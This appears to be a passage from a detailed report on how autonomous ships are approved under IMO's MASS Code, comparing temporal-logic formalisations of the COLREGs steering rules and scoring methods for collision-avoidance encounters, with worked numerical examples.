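Chapter 16, on safety of navigation, mentions the COLREGs twice. The first mention is general: a MASS should comply with them, along with the navigation requirements of SOLAS. The second comes under collision and grounding avoidance. There the Code asks that the navigation system give the ship some way of acting "in accordance with COLREG", so that it avoids collisions, groundings and allisions (in which a ship strikes a fixed object). Three "expected performances" go with this requirement:

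- Decisions to alter course or speed should be timely and within safe operating limits.
- Avoiding action should be based on an assessment of the risk and of what is necessary to avoid it.
- The action should not create another situation with an intolerable risk to the ship itself, other ships or the marine environment.

The first of these resembles Rule 8's requirement to act in "ample time", and the third resembles the same rule's warning about new close encounters. None of them covers the other things a navigator would look for, such as a turn large enough for the other ship to notice, a turn to starboard when two ships meet head-on, or the three stages of Rule 17. The definition of "intolerable risk" as a risk that is neither negligible nor tolerable is also of little help.

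These omissions matter because, under part III, a ship can meet a functional requirement by meeting all the expected performances attached to it. A ship could satisfy the three conditions above while regularly turning to port in head-on encounters, if it did so early and safely. It would still fail the general requirement to comply with the COLREGs. But that requirement has no expected performances of its own, so the applicant and the flag state must work out how to demonstrate compliance.

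The lookout provision is similarly general. The navigation system should maintain "adequate situational awareness" by continuously monitoring the necessary information, analysing it and predicting what will happen next. It does not mention sight or hearing, so the provision leaves open whether cameras and microphones satisfy Rule 5.

Annex 1, which lists the evidence for each approval step, does not mention the COLREGs at all. Its most important document for a tester is the verification and validation plan. In preparing the plan, the applicant should consider:

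- high-risk functions and components
- boundary conditions, safety requirements and constraints
- cybersecurity features that protect critical components
- wrong or unexpected inputs, including their order and timing
- reactions to faults and failures
- fail-safe modes and fallback states
- procedures for the tests
- hazards that the tests might themselves introduce

Much of this concerns faults and bad data. But a collision-avoidance system with perfect data and no faults can still turn 5 degrees when it should have turned 30. The plan would cover such an error mainly through the first two items, if the risk assessment ranks collision avoidance as a high-risk function (as any competent one should) and someone has written down what a good manoeuvre is.

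The applicant also submits a *regulatory gap analysis*, which documents where the ship departs from existing rules and explains why each alternative is equivalent to what the rule requires. A flag state could accept cameras in place of a bridge window, for instance, if they gave as good a view. The applicant cannot use the analysis to justify a failure to give way, because the COLREGs give a flag state no power to exempt its ships from the steering rules on the high seas.

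Section 9.13, a single sentence, requires transparency in the design of systems and in their decision-making. Chapter 10 adds that software should be "transparent and explainable" throughout its operational life, with auditable methods and data sources. It is uncertain how this applies to a neural network that turns AIS data directly into a rudder angle. Its developers could document the training data and test results, but might be unable to explain why the ship turned at a particular moment. A strict flag state could reject such a system, while a more lenient one might accept a record of its behaviour as a sufficient explanation.

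The rules on records are more precise. Ships should keep data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct the ship's operations and, where applicable, its automated decisions. The flag state and accident investigators can obtain these data on request. Investigators could then compare what the software detected with what it did, a comparison that is often difficult to make for a human officer.

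### As safe as a conventional ship

The Code's main criterion for approval is the level of safety, security and environmental protection "expected of a conventional ship". This phrase can be read in at least three ways.

One standard is statistical and requires the ship to have no more collisions than a comparable crewed ship. This is hard to show in a trial because collisions are rare. Suppose that crewed ships of some type had one collision in every 200 ship-years. An equally safe autonomous ship would have a 99.7 per cent chance of completing a six-month trial without a collision, and a ship with twenty times the collision rate would still have a 95 per cent chance. A trial without collisions is therefore weak evidence that the ship meets the standard. It is also unclear which crewed ships to use for comparison, since casualty rates differ greatly between flags.

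Under another reading, the ship should handle encounters as well as a competent crew would. This is far more practical to test, because testers can observe conduct in every encounter, not just the rare ones that end in a collision. But it requires a benchmark for good conduct, and experienced mariners disagree about the hard cases.

The word "expected" suggests a third reading. People expect a conventional ship to follow the rules, even though many ships sometimes do not. On this view, an applicant cannot defend a late turn by showing that human officers often turn late too. I find no provision that establishes which reading is correct, and the third still depends on the undefined terms in the COLREGs.

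The criterion works better for equipment than for collision avoidance. SOLAS contains detailed standards for systems such as fire detection, so an applicant can show that a remote system performs at least as well as the one it replaces. A collision-avoidance system replaces an officer's judgement, and no written standard describes how good that judgement is.

Removing the crew also complicates the comparison, because a ship with nobody aboard to injure could pose less total risk to life even if it collided slightly more often. An applicant might use the lower total to justify the extra collisions. The Code's objectives count against this, because they include letting all ships coexist safely without negatively affecting each other. However, the Code's main provision on risk assessment lists risks to persons on board, the environment and the MASS itself, but not to other ships. This is probably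 a drafting accident, since other provisions do protect other ships, but an assessor should make sure that the calculation includes the people aboard them.

### Who sets the pass mark

The Code contains no set of test encounters, no pass mark and no metric for COLREGs compliance, although methods of scoring encounters exist. Instead, the applicant develops evaluation criteria from the Code's principles and functional requirements and from the risk assessment, then agrees them with the flag state.

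Two flag states could therefore reach different results with the same software. One might agree to a minimum CPA of one nautical mile in open water, and another to half a mile. The crossing with a CPA of 0.71 miles would fail under the first flag and pass under the second. The Code offers some protection against owners switching to a more lenient flag, since a certificate lapses when a ship changes flag and the new flag state should issue another only when "fully satisfied". It does not prevent an owner from choosing the lenient flag from the start.

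This flexibility has advantages. A ferry in a sheltered fjord and an ore carrier in mid-ocean need different limits, and a limit fixed in 2026 could hold back better designs or be too easy for poor ones to meet. Flag states also have little experience on which to base a number. But applicants could still publish the criteria they agreed and their results, which would at least let others compare approvals.

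Many flag states will rely on classification societies, such as ABS, for the technical work. In its October 2024 requirements, ABS covered autonomous functions without implying that a vessel would be unmanned, and considered fully autonomous, unmanned vessels case by case. It described autonomous functions as choosing the most appropriate action instead of following predefined routines and scenarios. Passing a short, fixed list of test encounters is weak evidence for such a system, because the system may behave differently in encounters that are not on the list.

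ABS has since published requirements specifically for USVs. *ABS Rolls Out Classification Requirements for Unmanned Surface Vessels* (Schuler, 2026) reported on 2 December that they apply to commercial and government vessels under 500 gross tons that normally operate with nobody aboard. The requirements are goal-based, like part III of the MASS Code, and cover structures, machinery, onboard systems, autonomous and remote-control functions, and safe fallback arrangements. Owners of vessels under 24 metres long can choose between classification and independent third-party certification. The requirements therefore cover the small craft for which the MASS Code is only a suggestion, and government vessels that it excludes.

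ABS has approved two vessels from Saildrone, an American company that collects ocean data and does maritime surveillance. In 2023 the 10-metre Voyager became the first vessel built to class under ABS's requirements for autonomous and remote control functions, according to MarineLink's *First Marine Vehicle Classed Using ABS Autonomous Guide* (2023). ABS had earlier given it approval in principle, a preliminary judgement on the design. In August 2025, ABS (2025) announced that it had classed the 20-metre Surveyor, which it called the world's largest classed unmanned surface vehicle. Seapower's *American Bureau of Shipping Issues Full Class for Saildrone Surveyor* reports that ABS used its rules for light warships, patrol vessels and high-speed naval vessels, and gave the Surveyor an "AUTONOMOUS" notation.

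These approvals show that a classification society will certify an uncrewed vessel. They are poor precedents for a large cargo ship, which takes much longer to turn and stop and can do far more damage. Both also predate the MASS Code. A class certificate records that the vessel met the society's rules, but it doesn't show outsiders which encounters the software faced or how close the vessel came to other traffic.

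ABS and its partners are starting with a narrower goal for large merchant ships. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) describes a concept study for a very large ore carrier whose bridge would be empty only in defined low-risk conditions, such as an open-ocean passage. The study is not an approval, but it illustrates how an applicant can reduce what it has to prove by limiting the operational envelope. If the ship calls an officer back before traffic builds up, the applicant needs less evidence of how the ship navigates on its own in crowded water. However, the applicant must also show that the ship detects the traffic in time and that the officer reaches the bridge ready to take over.

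Some governments may add their own requirements. After a collision on Lake Erie, the US National Transportation Safety Board recommended national safety standards for uncrewed vessels, according to The Waterways Journal's *NTSB Recommends Stronger Uncrewed Vessel Standards* (2026).

### The timetable to a mandatory code

IMO plans to replace the current Code with a mandatory one under SOLAS. When it announced the Code's adoption, IMO (2026) gave these dates:

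| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2026 | The non-mandatory Code takes effect |
| December 2026 | The Maritime Safety Committee resumes work on a framework for an "experience-building phase" |
| 2028 | Development of the mandatory Code and consideration of a new SOLAS chapter |
| By 1 July 2030 | Expected adoption of the mandatory Code |
| 1 January 2032 | Entry into force |

The December session had not taken place by 5 December. IMO's invitation, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), schedules it for 14 to 18 December.

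The experience-building phase is meant to supply evidence for the mandatory version. According to IMO, the working group ran out of time in May to discuss the phase's framework. Japan had already proposed a standard feedback form with three categories, and One Sea, an industry association, had asked for standardised data collection and strict deadlines. Some delegations wanted to keep the reporting burden low, and others warned against putting the 2030 date ahead of the quality of the rules. Japan also reported on trials with four vessels and two remote operations centres, and Russia reported on its experience with MASS under its flag.

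The draft instructions for the December working group include a reporting template and specifications for a data repository. Accident reports alone, from a few ships over a few years, would provide almost no information about collision avoidance. If operators also report ordinary encounters, including the distances, the manoeuvres and the occasions on which a person took over, governments could compare ships approved under different criteria and begin to agree on a common pass mark.

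## How are the rules turned into conditions a computer can check?

A recorded encounter consists of times, positions, headings and speeds. To check by computer whether the ships followed the COLREGs, a tester has to restate the rules in terms of those quantities and supply the numbers that the treaty leaves out. Several research groups have done this with *temporal logic*, a formal language for stating what must hold always, eventually, or until something else happens. An engineer first defines simple statements about the ships at one moment, then combines them into rules about what happens over time.

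### Statements about one moment

Logicians call a statement that is either true or false at a given time a *predicate*. Krasowski and Althoff treat own ship as the give-way vessel in a crossing when three predicates are true together:

- The target lies between 5 and 112.5 degrees to starboard of own ship's bow.
- The target's heading is between 5 and 175 degrees to port of own ship's heading.
- The ships are on a collision course.

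The 112.5 degrees comes from Rule 13, which defines overtaking. Rule 14 gives no angle for a head-on encounter, so the researchers chose the 5 degrees that separates it from a crossing.

The condition "on a collision course" has two more numerical thresholds. The ships' relative motion must bring them within a danger zone around the target ship. The zone's radius is three times the target's length, so a near miss also counts. The ships must also be closing fast enough to cover the distance between them within 420 seconds.

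In the earlier crossing example, own ship steers north and the target, bearing 040, steers west, both at 12 knots. The first two predicates are true from the start, so the result depends on the third.

Other predicates compare the present with the past. Own ship has made a proper crossing manoeuvre if it is heading at least 20 degrees further to starboard than when the encounter began. A 5-degree turn fails this test even if it raises the CPA to a safe distance. Slowing down without turning also fails, however early the ship does it, although Rule 8 sometimes requires a ship to slow down.

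### Always, eventually and until

Temporal logic adds three operators. $G$ ("always") means that a statement holds at every later moment, $F$ ("eventually") that it holds at one later moment at least, and $A\ U\ B$ ("until") that $A$ holds up to the moment when $B$ does. A subscript limits the time in which to look. With Krasowski and Althoff's numbers filled in, in seconds, the rule for giving way in a crossing is:

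$$G\big(\text{lasting crossing}\Rightarrow F_{[0,130]}(\text{starboard turn})\wedge F_{[60,200]}(\neg\,\text{collision course})\big)$$

The arrow means "if … then", $\wedge$ means "and", and $\neg$ means "not". If a crossing lasts for at least 60 seconds, own ship must complete a turn of at least 20 degrees to starboard within 130 seconds of the crossing's start, and must be off the collision course at some moment between 60 and 200 seconds after the start. The 130 seconds include the 60 a human operator would need to decide that the encounter is persisting and 70 for the manoeuvre.

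These numbers in effect define "early". Suppose the two ships in the example were on an exact collision course. They close at 17 knots, so the 420-second condition first becomes true when they are 2 miles apart. If own ship then uses all the time the formula permits, it completes its 20-degree turn at a distance of about 1.4 miles, less than five minutes before the collision would have happened. That may be early enough for the 175-metre container ship in Krasowski and Althoff's experiments, but it seems very unlikely to be early enough for a loaded supertanker.

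The rule for the stand-on vessel is shorter:

$$G\big(\text{stand-on}\Rightarrow(\text{no turning}\ U\ \neg\,\text{stand-on})\big)$$

Whenever own ship is the stand-on vessel, it must not turn until it stops being the stand-on vessel. "No turning" means a change of course of less than 10 degrees. The predicate does not mention speed, although Rule 17 requires the vessel to keep both. A ship that stopped its engines in front of the give-way vessel would satisfy the formula as written. (The planner in the same paper does hold the speed constant, so the gap matters only to somebody who borrows the formula to test another system.)

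Under the usual definition of "until", $B$ must eventually happen. If the recording stops while own ship is still standing on, the formula is false, and a vessel that has followed the rules fails the test.

### By how much?

A true-or-false result doesn't distinguish a ship that misses the required distance by ten metres from one that misses it by a mile. *Robustness* measures by how much a recorded track satisfies a formula (positive) or violates it (negative). *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition. Each predicate gets a margin, such as the actual distance minus the required one. "Not" reverses the sign. "And" takes the smaller of two margins and "or" the larger. "Always" takes the smallest margin over time, and "eventually" the largest.

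Take the requirement that the ships always stay more than $D$ nautical miles apart, and suppose that neither manoeuvres. The smallest distance is the CPA, 0.71 miles, so the robustness is

$$\rho=\min_t\big(d(t)-D\big)=0.71-D$$

If the tester requires 1 mile, the result is 0.71 − 1 = −0.29, which is a violation. If the tester requires half a mile, the result is 0.71 − 0.5 = +0.21, and the same track passes.

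The result also depends on how the tester records and scales the data. A log with one position every five minutes would include the distances of 1.0 mile at 25 and 30 minutes but omit the 0.71 miles in between, so the robustness against a 1-mile requirement would be zero.

A formula that mixes distances with angles must also put their margins on a common scale before it can take the smaller one. Some versions divide each margin by the ship's top speed or fastest rate of turn to convert it to seconds. At a top speed of 12 knots, a shortfall of 0.29 miles becomes about 88 seconds. If the ship can turn at 0.03 radians per second, a turn that is 10 degrees too small becomes about 6 seconds. The distance shortfall therefore determines the score, though a different scale could make the turn determine it instead.

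Error in the track also affects the robustness. The 5-degree course error considered earlier puts the CPA between 0.37 and 1.05 miles, so the robustness lies between −0.63 and +0.05 against the 1-mile requirement, and between −0.13 and +0.55 against the half-mile one. Neither verdict is certain, because both ranges include negative and positive values.

In *Staying on Spec*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) compute such intervals deliberately by predicting the region the other vessel could reach and finding the lowest and highest robustness within it. In a laboratory pool, a model tugboat met a model drillship and took evasive action as soon as the upper end of the interval showed a possible encounter. The tugboat had no collisions in 40 encounters, compared with five in 40 using ordinary temporal logic on a single predicted track and one in 40 using a much simpler monitor based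 on TCPA. The intervals clearly helped the logic, but a difference of one collision is too small to show that they beat the TCPA monitor. That monitor, however, also missed an encounter and sometimes reacted too early or too late.

### The threshold also creates the duty

So far $D$ has been a pass-or-fail standard for own ship. But a ship has to give way only if a risk of collision exists, so a formula also needs a threshold for that risk. Suppose the tester uses $D$ for both, so that a risk exists whenever the computed CPA is less than $D$.

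If $D$ is 1 mile, a CPA of 0.71 miles counts as a risk of collision. Own ship has the target to starboard and must give way, so it breaks the rule if it holds its course. If $D$ is half a mile, the same CPA is not a risk, so there is no give-way vessel and own ship complies even if it holds its course.

An "if … then" rule counts as met whenever the "if" part is false, which Müller and colleagues call *vacuous* satisfaction. The robustness of such a rule is the larger of the margin by which the "if" part is false and the margin by which the "then" part is true. Own ship would therefore score at least +0.21 with the half-mile threshold, whatever it did. Under the stricter threshold, a ship that turned early and well might get a similar score. To tell the cases apart, Müller and colleagues calculate separate numbers for the trigger and the response. A test report should include both numbers,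 or at least the number of encounters in which a duty arose.

With Krasowski and Althoff's numbers, the check is lenient on this crossing. If the target is also a 175-metre ship, the danger zone around it has a radius of 525 metres. The CPA is about 1,310 metres, so the collision-course predicate is never true, even with the allowance they make for own ship going 1 metre per second faster or slower. Own ship could hold its course and let the target cross a mile ahead of its bow, and no violation would be recorded.

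The choice also affects the target, which has to stand on only if a risk exists. If own ship's designers chose half a mile and the target's chose 1 mile, each vessel would comply with its own version of the rules, but the target would hold its course and wait for own ship to give way, and own ship would not do so because its software detected no risk.

### Two translations compared

Krasowski and Althoff began with *metric* temporal logic, which attaches time limits to the operators. In *Temporal Logic Formalization of Marine Traffic Rules*, they built the rules from modular predicates with adjustable parameters and evaluated them on the recorded tracks of more than 1,200 vessels off the United States. The 2024 version adds a last-minute manoeuvre. Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues, who work at the classification society DNV, cover more rules in *Formalizing Testing of Collision Avoidance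 Systems using Signal Temporal Logic* (2025). *Signal* temporal logic applies the same operators to measured quantities such as distance and speed, and includes a robustness value that measures how strongly a rule is satisfied or violated.

| | Metric version (2021, revised 2024) | Signal version (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules covered | 6 and 13 to 17, for two power-driven vessels | 2, 6, 8 and 13 to 17 |
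| Overtaking sector | Begins 112.5° from the bow | Begins 112.5° from the bow |
| Risk of collision | Passing within three target lengths, at most 420 s away | Entry criteria from earlier work by Woerner |
| Turn by the give-way vessel | At least 20°, within 130 s | A minimum change set by the tester, made before the ships' distance regions meet |
| Keeping course and speed | Less than 10° of turn; no limit on speed changes | Limits on changes of both |
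| Stand-on vessel may act | No such stage | Target 7 minutes away |
| Stand-on vessel must act | Target could reach its path within 180 s | Target 5 minutes away, and never closer than 2 |
| Safe speed | Anything up to the ship's maximum | 2 to 20 knots, with the upper limit reduced by conditions |
| Origin of the numbers | 112.5° from Rule 13; the rest tuned by hand | 112.5° from Rule 13; the rest "suggestions" |

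Only one number in the table comes from the treaty. Krasowski and Althoff tuned theirs so that a ship could satisfy all the formulas together. For example, own ship must detect an encounter early enough that its give-way manoeuvre does not trigger the emergency rule. This tuning makes the rules consistent but does not ensure that they match what mariners do. Pedersen and colleagues expect their values to vary with the ship and location, and plan to adjust them using AIS records, accidents and interviews with navigators. The numbers also differ between papers by the same researchers. Dietrich and colleagues doubled the head-on sector from 5 to 10 degrees either side of the bow, and shortened the times to a few seconds to fit the pool.

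The biggest difference concerns the three stages of Rule 17 (must stand on, may act, must act). Krasowski and Althoff go straight from the first stage to the last. Own ship must stand on until the target could physically reach own ship's path within three minutes, and must then manoeuvre.

Pedersen and colleagues keep all three stages by drawing circles. Suppose a target is going to hit own ship in seven minutes. By then own ship will have reached a point some way ahead, so the target must now be somewhere on a circle around that point, with a radius equal to the distance the target covers in seven minutes. In their illustration own ship makes 14 knots and the target 16, which gives these limits:

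| Time to collision | Circle ahead of own ship | Circle astern of own ship | Once the target is inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 3.5 miles | 0.23 miles | Own ship may manoeuvre |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 miles | 0.17 miles | Own ship must manoeuvre |
| 2 minutes | 1.0 mile | 0.07 miles | Own ship has failed |

Astern, the smallest circle is only about 120 metres away, because a ship overtaking 2 knots faster closes only that distance in two minutes. Pedersen and colleagues therefore add minimum distances based on the target's size and speed.

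A permission such as "may act" needs no formula of its own, because the tester stops penalising manoeuvres once the target is inside the 7-minute circle. The published formula does not fully enforce the 5-minute duty, because it uses only the outer and inner circles. A stand-on vessel that did nothing until three minutes before the predicted collision would still pass if it then kept the target out of the inner circle.

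In a simulated test of these formulas, own ship met one vessel head-on while it was the stand-on vessel for a second, which was crossing from port. When own ship turned to starboard, it passed close behind the second vessel and scored −1.0 on Rule 17, the worst possible result. When it turned a full circle before going to starboard, it got a perfect score of +1.0. Rule 17 may well permit that circle if it began inside the seven minutes, but few mariners would describe it as keeping course and speed, so the score is a good reason to carry out the planned interviews.

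Pedersen and colleagues also object to the order in which Krasowski and Althoff rank their rules. The duty to stand on comes last, so own ship becomes the give-way vessel as soon as the geometry fits one of the give-way rules. Suppose a faster ship comes up from behind on own ship's starboard side, draws level and begins to cut across. It is now forward of the overtaking sector, to starboard and heading left, so the formulas classify the encounter as a crossing and make own ship give way. Under Rule 13, the other ship is still overtaking and must keep clear until it is finally past. The objection looks right to me. Krasowski and Althoff's system already keeps a give-way duty in force until the danger is over, and it would need to do the same for the duty to stand on.

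### What resists translation

Rule 2, on good seamanship, is the hardest to formalise because its demands are open-ended. Pedersen and colleagues test it by checking that the blocking areas around the two ships never overlap. This catches a ship that gets too close, but not a master who should have posted an extra lookout or called an engineer to stand by. Krasowski and Althoff had the same difficulty with their emergency rule. They could not formally specify how to minimise the risk of collision because the COLREGs do not explain what that involves, so they programmed three manoeuvres instead: turn 90 degrees, steer behind the other vessel's stern, or accelerate away. A tester can check whether the ship carried out the right one of the three, but not whether it was the best response.

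A formula for safe speed, which Rule 6 requires, can test almost nothing. Krasowski and Althoff's condition is that the speed lies between zero and the ship's maximum. Any ship that is not moving backwards meets it, so they leave it out of their final rulebook. Pedersen and colleagues have a better formula, which rates visibility, traffic and distance to shore from 0 to 1 and lowers the permitted speed as the ratings fall. But it omits several of Rule 6's factors, including the ship's stopping distance and the chance that radar misses a small boat. Someone must also choose the weight of each rating.

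The lookout rule is hard to formalise for another reason. These formulas take the ships' positions as given, and Krasowski and Althoff assume that own ship observes the other vessel without error. A vessel that noticed a fishing boat two minutes late would fail only if the delay spoiled its manoeuvre. Testing the lookout itself requires comparing what was there with what the sensors reported, which tests the equipment and tracking software.

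The rules on restricted visibility and signals are easier to write in logic than to check against the available data. An engineer could easily write Rule 19's restriction on turning to port as a formula, but it would need a predicate for whether the ships are in sight of one another, which a log of positions and speeds cannot supply. Neither of the two main translations includes the rule. "If the ship turns to starboard in sight of another, it sounds one short blast" is also easy to write in temporal logic, but a simulator without sound cannot check it. Whether a vessel correctly recognises two red lights on a dark horizon depends on its cameras.

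### Graded alternatives

Some of the vagueness comes from words like "safe" and "substantial", which have no sharp boundary in ordinary use. *Fuzzy logic* gives them degrees of truth between 0 and 1. A designer might say that a passing distance of half a mile is not safe, that 1 mile is fully safe, and that the degree rises steadily in between. The crossing at 0.71 miles would then be safe to degree 0.41. Robustness is also graded, but it measures the distance from a sharp boundary at zero, whereas fuzzy logic replaces the boundary with a gradual transition.

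This is closer to how a navigator talks, and it avoids a sudden change of verdict between 0.99 and 1.01 miles. But the designer now has to choose two endpoints and a curve instead of one threshold, and a regulator who must approve or reject the vessel still needs a cut-off.

Another common substitute is to surround each target with a region that own ship must not enter. *A COLREGs-Compliant Motion Planner for Autonomous Maneuvering of Marine Vessels* (2020) notes that the COLREGs do not define these regions and that engineers have built them in several ways. Other planners add up penalties for closeness, late action and wrong turns, and choose the manoeuvre with the lowest total. Krasowski and Althoff criticise such methods because they usually fail to capture the order of events and often leave the interpretation of the rules opaque. For example, it is hard to tell from a list of penalty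 weights whether the ship will ever turn to port in a head-on encounter.

### One reading of the law

A lawyer could object that a formula is only one engineer's reading of the COLREGs. A court would ask whether the action was early and substantial in the circumstances, not whether own ship turned 20 degrees within 130 seconds, and might find against a vessel with a perfect score. The precision of the formulas may also lead people to read "complies with Rule 15" as a legal finding, when it means only that the vessel complied with one version of the rule under a particular set of thresholds.

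I think the objection is correct, but it applies to every autonomous vessel, since any collision-avoidance system contains some interpretation of the rules. Writing that interpretation as a formula lets other people find mistakes in it. Pedersen and colleagues could identify the problem with overtaking because Krasowski and Althoff had published their ranking.

The published definitions contain another gap. If two ships of equal speed are on an exact collision course and the target is 4 degrees to starboard of own ship's bow, the target's heading is 8 degrees from exactly opposite. The formulas don't classify this as a crossing, which requires the target to be at least 5 degrees off the bow, or as a head-on encounter, which requires a heading within 5 degrees of opposite. So neither ship has any duty until the emergency rule applies. The formulas omit Rule 14's clause on doubt, which would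 lead a navigator to treat the encounter as head-on. Widening the head-on limits to 10 degrees, as Dietrich and colleagues do, fixes this case but moves the gap to slightly larger angles.

Formal rules can also leave priorities undecided where the law does. Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*, rank avoiding a collision above the encounter rules, based on Rule 2. They do not rank giving way against standing on, because the COLREGs don't. They prove that adding priorities to the published order can only narrow the set of plans that count as legal. A regulator could add that giving way comes first, for example, but a manufacturer could not use an addition to legalise behaviour that the original order ruled out.

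Conditions written in temporal logic are open to inspection, but few people can read both the logic and a radar screen well enough to inspect them. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, suggest giving remote operators displays that trace the vessel's actions to particular rules and show robustness as a coloured map. For approval, a simpler step would be to print the thresholds next to every result and rerun the same tracks with stricter and looser ones. A flag state would then see which verdicts depend on the threshold, and could ask a mariner what value is right for that ship.

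## How is an encounter scored, and what counts as a pass?

A grade can show differences between two versions of a collision-avoidance system that a pass-or-fail verdict would not. Both versions might avoid every collision in a set of simulated encounters, but the newer one might pass twice as far from other ships, or it might have started to weave in a way that would confuse their crews. Grades also help testers find the weakest runs among thousands for an experienced mariner to review. Temporal-logic robustness is one kind of grade, but it usually depends on the single worst margin. Other methods score several aspects of a manoeuvre and combine the scores.

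### Separate scores for safety and compliance

In *Quantifying Protocol Evaluation for Autonomous Collision Avoidance*, Woerner, Benjamin and colleagues (2018) wanted to create a "road test" for autonomous vessels. They complained that many researchers claimed COLREGs compliance without saying which rules they meant or how they measured it. For example, one published system eliminated turns to port in head-on encounters but did not seem to prefer turns large enough for the other ship to notice.

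The method gives each encounter two scores, both from 0 to 100 per cent. The *safety* score depends on how close the ships came and which way they were pointing when they were closest. The *protocol compliance* score depends on what the applicable rule required. A ship can do well on one and badly on the other, for instance by turning the right way but passing too close.

The tester sets four values for the distance part of the safety score: a preferred distance, a minimum acceptable one, a near miss and a collision. In the simplest version, the score falls in straight lines from 100 per cent at the preferred distance to zero at the collision distance. Crossing close ahead of a ship is more dangerous than crossing at the same distance behind it, so the angle part of the score is low if either ship's bow points towards the other at the closest approach.

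The tester then chooses how to combine the two parts, and the choice can matter more than the manoeuvre. Take the earlier crossing, in which neither ship manoeuvres and the CPA is 0.71 nautical miles. Suppose the tester awards 100 per cent for 1 mile and 60 per cent for half a mile, which gives a distance score of 77 per cent. At the closest approach the target is 45 degrees off own ship's bow. If ships get full marks for angles of 80 degrees or more, the angle score is

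$$\frac{1-\cos 45^\circ}{1-\cos 80^\circ}=0.35$$

Own ship is well behind the target's beam by then, so the target's own angle costs nothing.

| How the tester combines the two | Safety score |
|---|---|
| Multiply them | 27% |
| Average them with equal weights | 56% |
| Use the distance score, plus a bonus of up to a fifth for a good angle | 82% |

Woerner and colleagues offer all three. They suggest multiplying when a vessel must do well on both parts, because an average lets a strong result on one part make up for a weak result on the other.

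The compliance score starts at 100 per cent and falls with each fault. A give-way vessel loses marks for acting late, making a change too small to notice, passing too close or hindering the stand-on vessel. The method measures delay as the share of the detection distance that the vessel uses up before it turns. If the vessel detects the target at 7.8 miles and turns at 3.6 miles, it has used up 54 per cent of the distance, so it loses 54 per cent of the maximum penalty the tester has set for delay.

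A stand-on vessel loses marks if it turns by more than 2 degrees, and the penalty reaches its maximum at 30 degrees. It also loses marks for changing speed. The method makes allowances for action in extremis and for manoeuvres the ship would have made anyway, such as slowing down to pick up a pilot.

Rule 8 requires a "readily apparent" change, which Woerner and colleagues set by default at a turn of 30 degrees. They report that this is common practice, while case law suggests 35. A turn of less than 30 degrees carries a penalty of up to 50 per cent, in proportion to the shortfall. But by default the method ignores any such penalty below 30 per cent, which lowers the effective limit to 12 degrees. A turn of 13 degrees, for example, loses no marks. A turn of 5 degrees at constant speed keeps only 29 per cent of its marks, because the penalty for an unnoticeable change of speed then applies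 as well.

Woerner and colleagues acknowledge that the scores depend largely on the evaluator's settings. They let whoever tunes the method, or the certifying agency, set the pass mark.

### The Norwegian method

Researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) developed this approach further. *Safety and COLREG evaluation for marine collision avoidance algorithms* (2023) expresses part of the steering rules as mathematical formulas and presents its choice of parameters and weights as an interpretation of the COLREGs. In tests on simulated encounters and on real ships in normal operation, the method identified the type of encounter correctly and penalised undesired behaviour. The researchers also concluded from the results that more work was needed on what the rules mean in angles, speeds and distances. In the NTNU doctoral thesis *Topics on Marine Collision Avoidance*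 (2022), Hagen had looked for such values in the behaviour of conventional ships but could not fully establish them.

Tengesdal and Johansen, in *Simulation Framework and Software Environment for Evaluating Automatic Ship Collision Avoidance Algorithms*, built the method into a simulator that uses real sea charts. It adjusts the scores where land or shallow water limits a ship's options. In one simulated head-on encounter off Ålesund, both ships scored 1.0 for safety. Own ship scored 0.83 on Rule 14, and the other ship, which turned later, scored 0.54.

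Another simulation had four ships, so own ship had three duties at once.

| Own ship's duty | Score on the main rule | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Give way to a crossing ship | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Turn to starboard for a ship met head-on | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Stand on for another crossing ship | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Own ship turned late for the first ship and did not give way properly to the second, but it kept far enough from both to get full marks for safety, a difference that a single combined score would not have shown.

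The perfect safety score in the last row is puzzling, because Tengesdal and Johansen write that own ship nearly collided with the third ship, which had failed to give way. If so, the score suggests that the distance limits were too low. The perfect score for standing on is also doubtful, since Rule 17 requires a stand-on vessel to act in extremis. Woerner and colleagues note that courts have repeatedly assigned part of the blame, usually a quarter, to stand-on vessels that failed to manoeuvre before a collision.

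### Scoring a USV's manoeuvres

The US Office of Naval Research funded a method with a narrower purpose, to judge whether each new version of an unmanned surface vessel's software was better than the last. In *An approach to establishing evaluation criteria for unmanned surface vessel manoeuvres*, Heistand and Payne modelled it on a teacher's marking scheme, with a separate mark for each criterion and a weighted average for the overall grade.

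The operator first sets a minimum CPA. Four ranges then determine what the vessel does as another one approaches.

| Range | What the vessel does | What the range depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Detects the other vessel and starts to assess it | Sensors and conditions |
| Give-way | May start to manoeuvre, if it is the give-way vessel | Characteristics of both vessels |
| Doubt | Starts to act to preserve the minimum CPA, even though it is the stand-on vessel | Characteristics of both vessels |
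| Extremis | Acts to avoid a collision or reduce its effects | A fixed value for the vessel |

The doubt range gives a distance for the second stage of Rule 17, when the stand-on vessel may act. The extremis range should mark the third stage, but one of the two calculations Heistand and Payne suggest for it does not match the rule. Rule 17 makes action compulsory when the *give-way* vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone. Their calculation checks whether the *stand-on* vessel can still escape alone while the other holds its course. For two similar ships the difference is probably small. But an agile stand-on USV could still avoid a loaded tanker long after the tanker could no longer avoid the USV. The software would then treat a compulsory manoeuvre as optional, although the doubt range should have made it act by then.

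Heistand and Payne refer to twelve metrics, but their table and formula contain ten. Each gives a mark from 0 to 1.

| Metric | How the vessel earns marks | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Size of course change | Full marks for 30 degrees or more | 1 |
| Size of speed change | Full marks for 5 knots or more | 1 |
| Number of course changes | Fewer is better, with no marks for ten | 1 |
| Number of speed changes | Fewer is better, with no marks for ten | 1 |
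| Course indecision | Little time spent switching between courses | 1 |
| Speed indecision | Little time spent switching between speeds | 1 |
| Distance travelled | A track close to the shortest route | 1 |
| Lateness | Arrival close to the expected time | 1 |
| Minimum range | Closest distance as a share of the required distance | 3 |
| Bow crossing | Full marks for crossing no closer ahead than the other vessel travels in six minutes | 2 |

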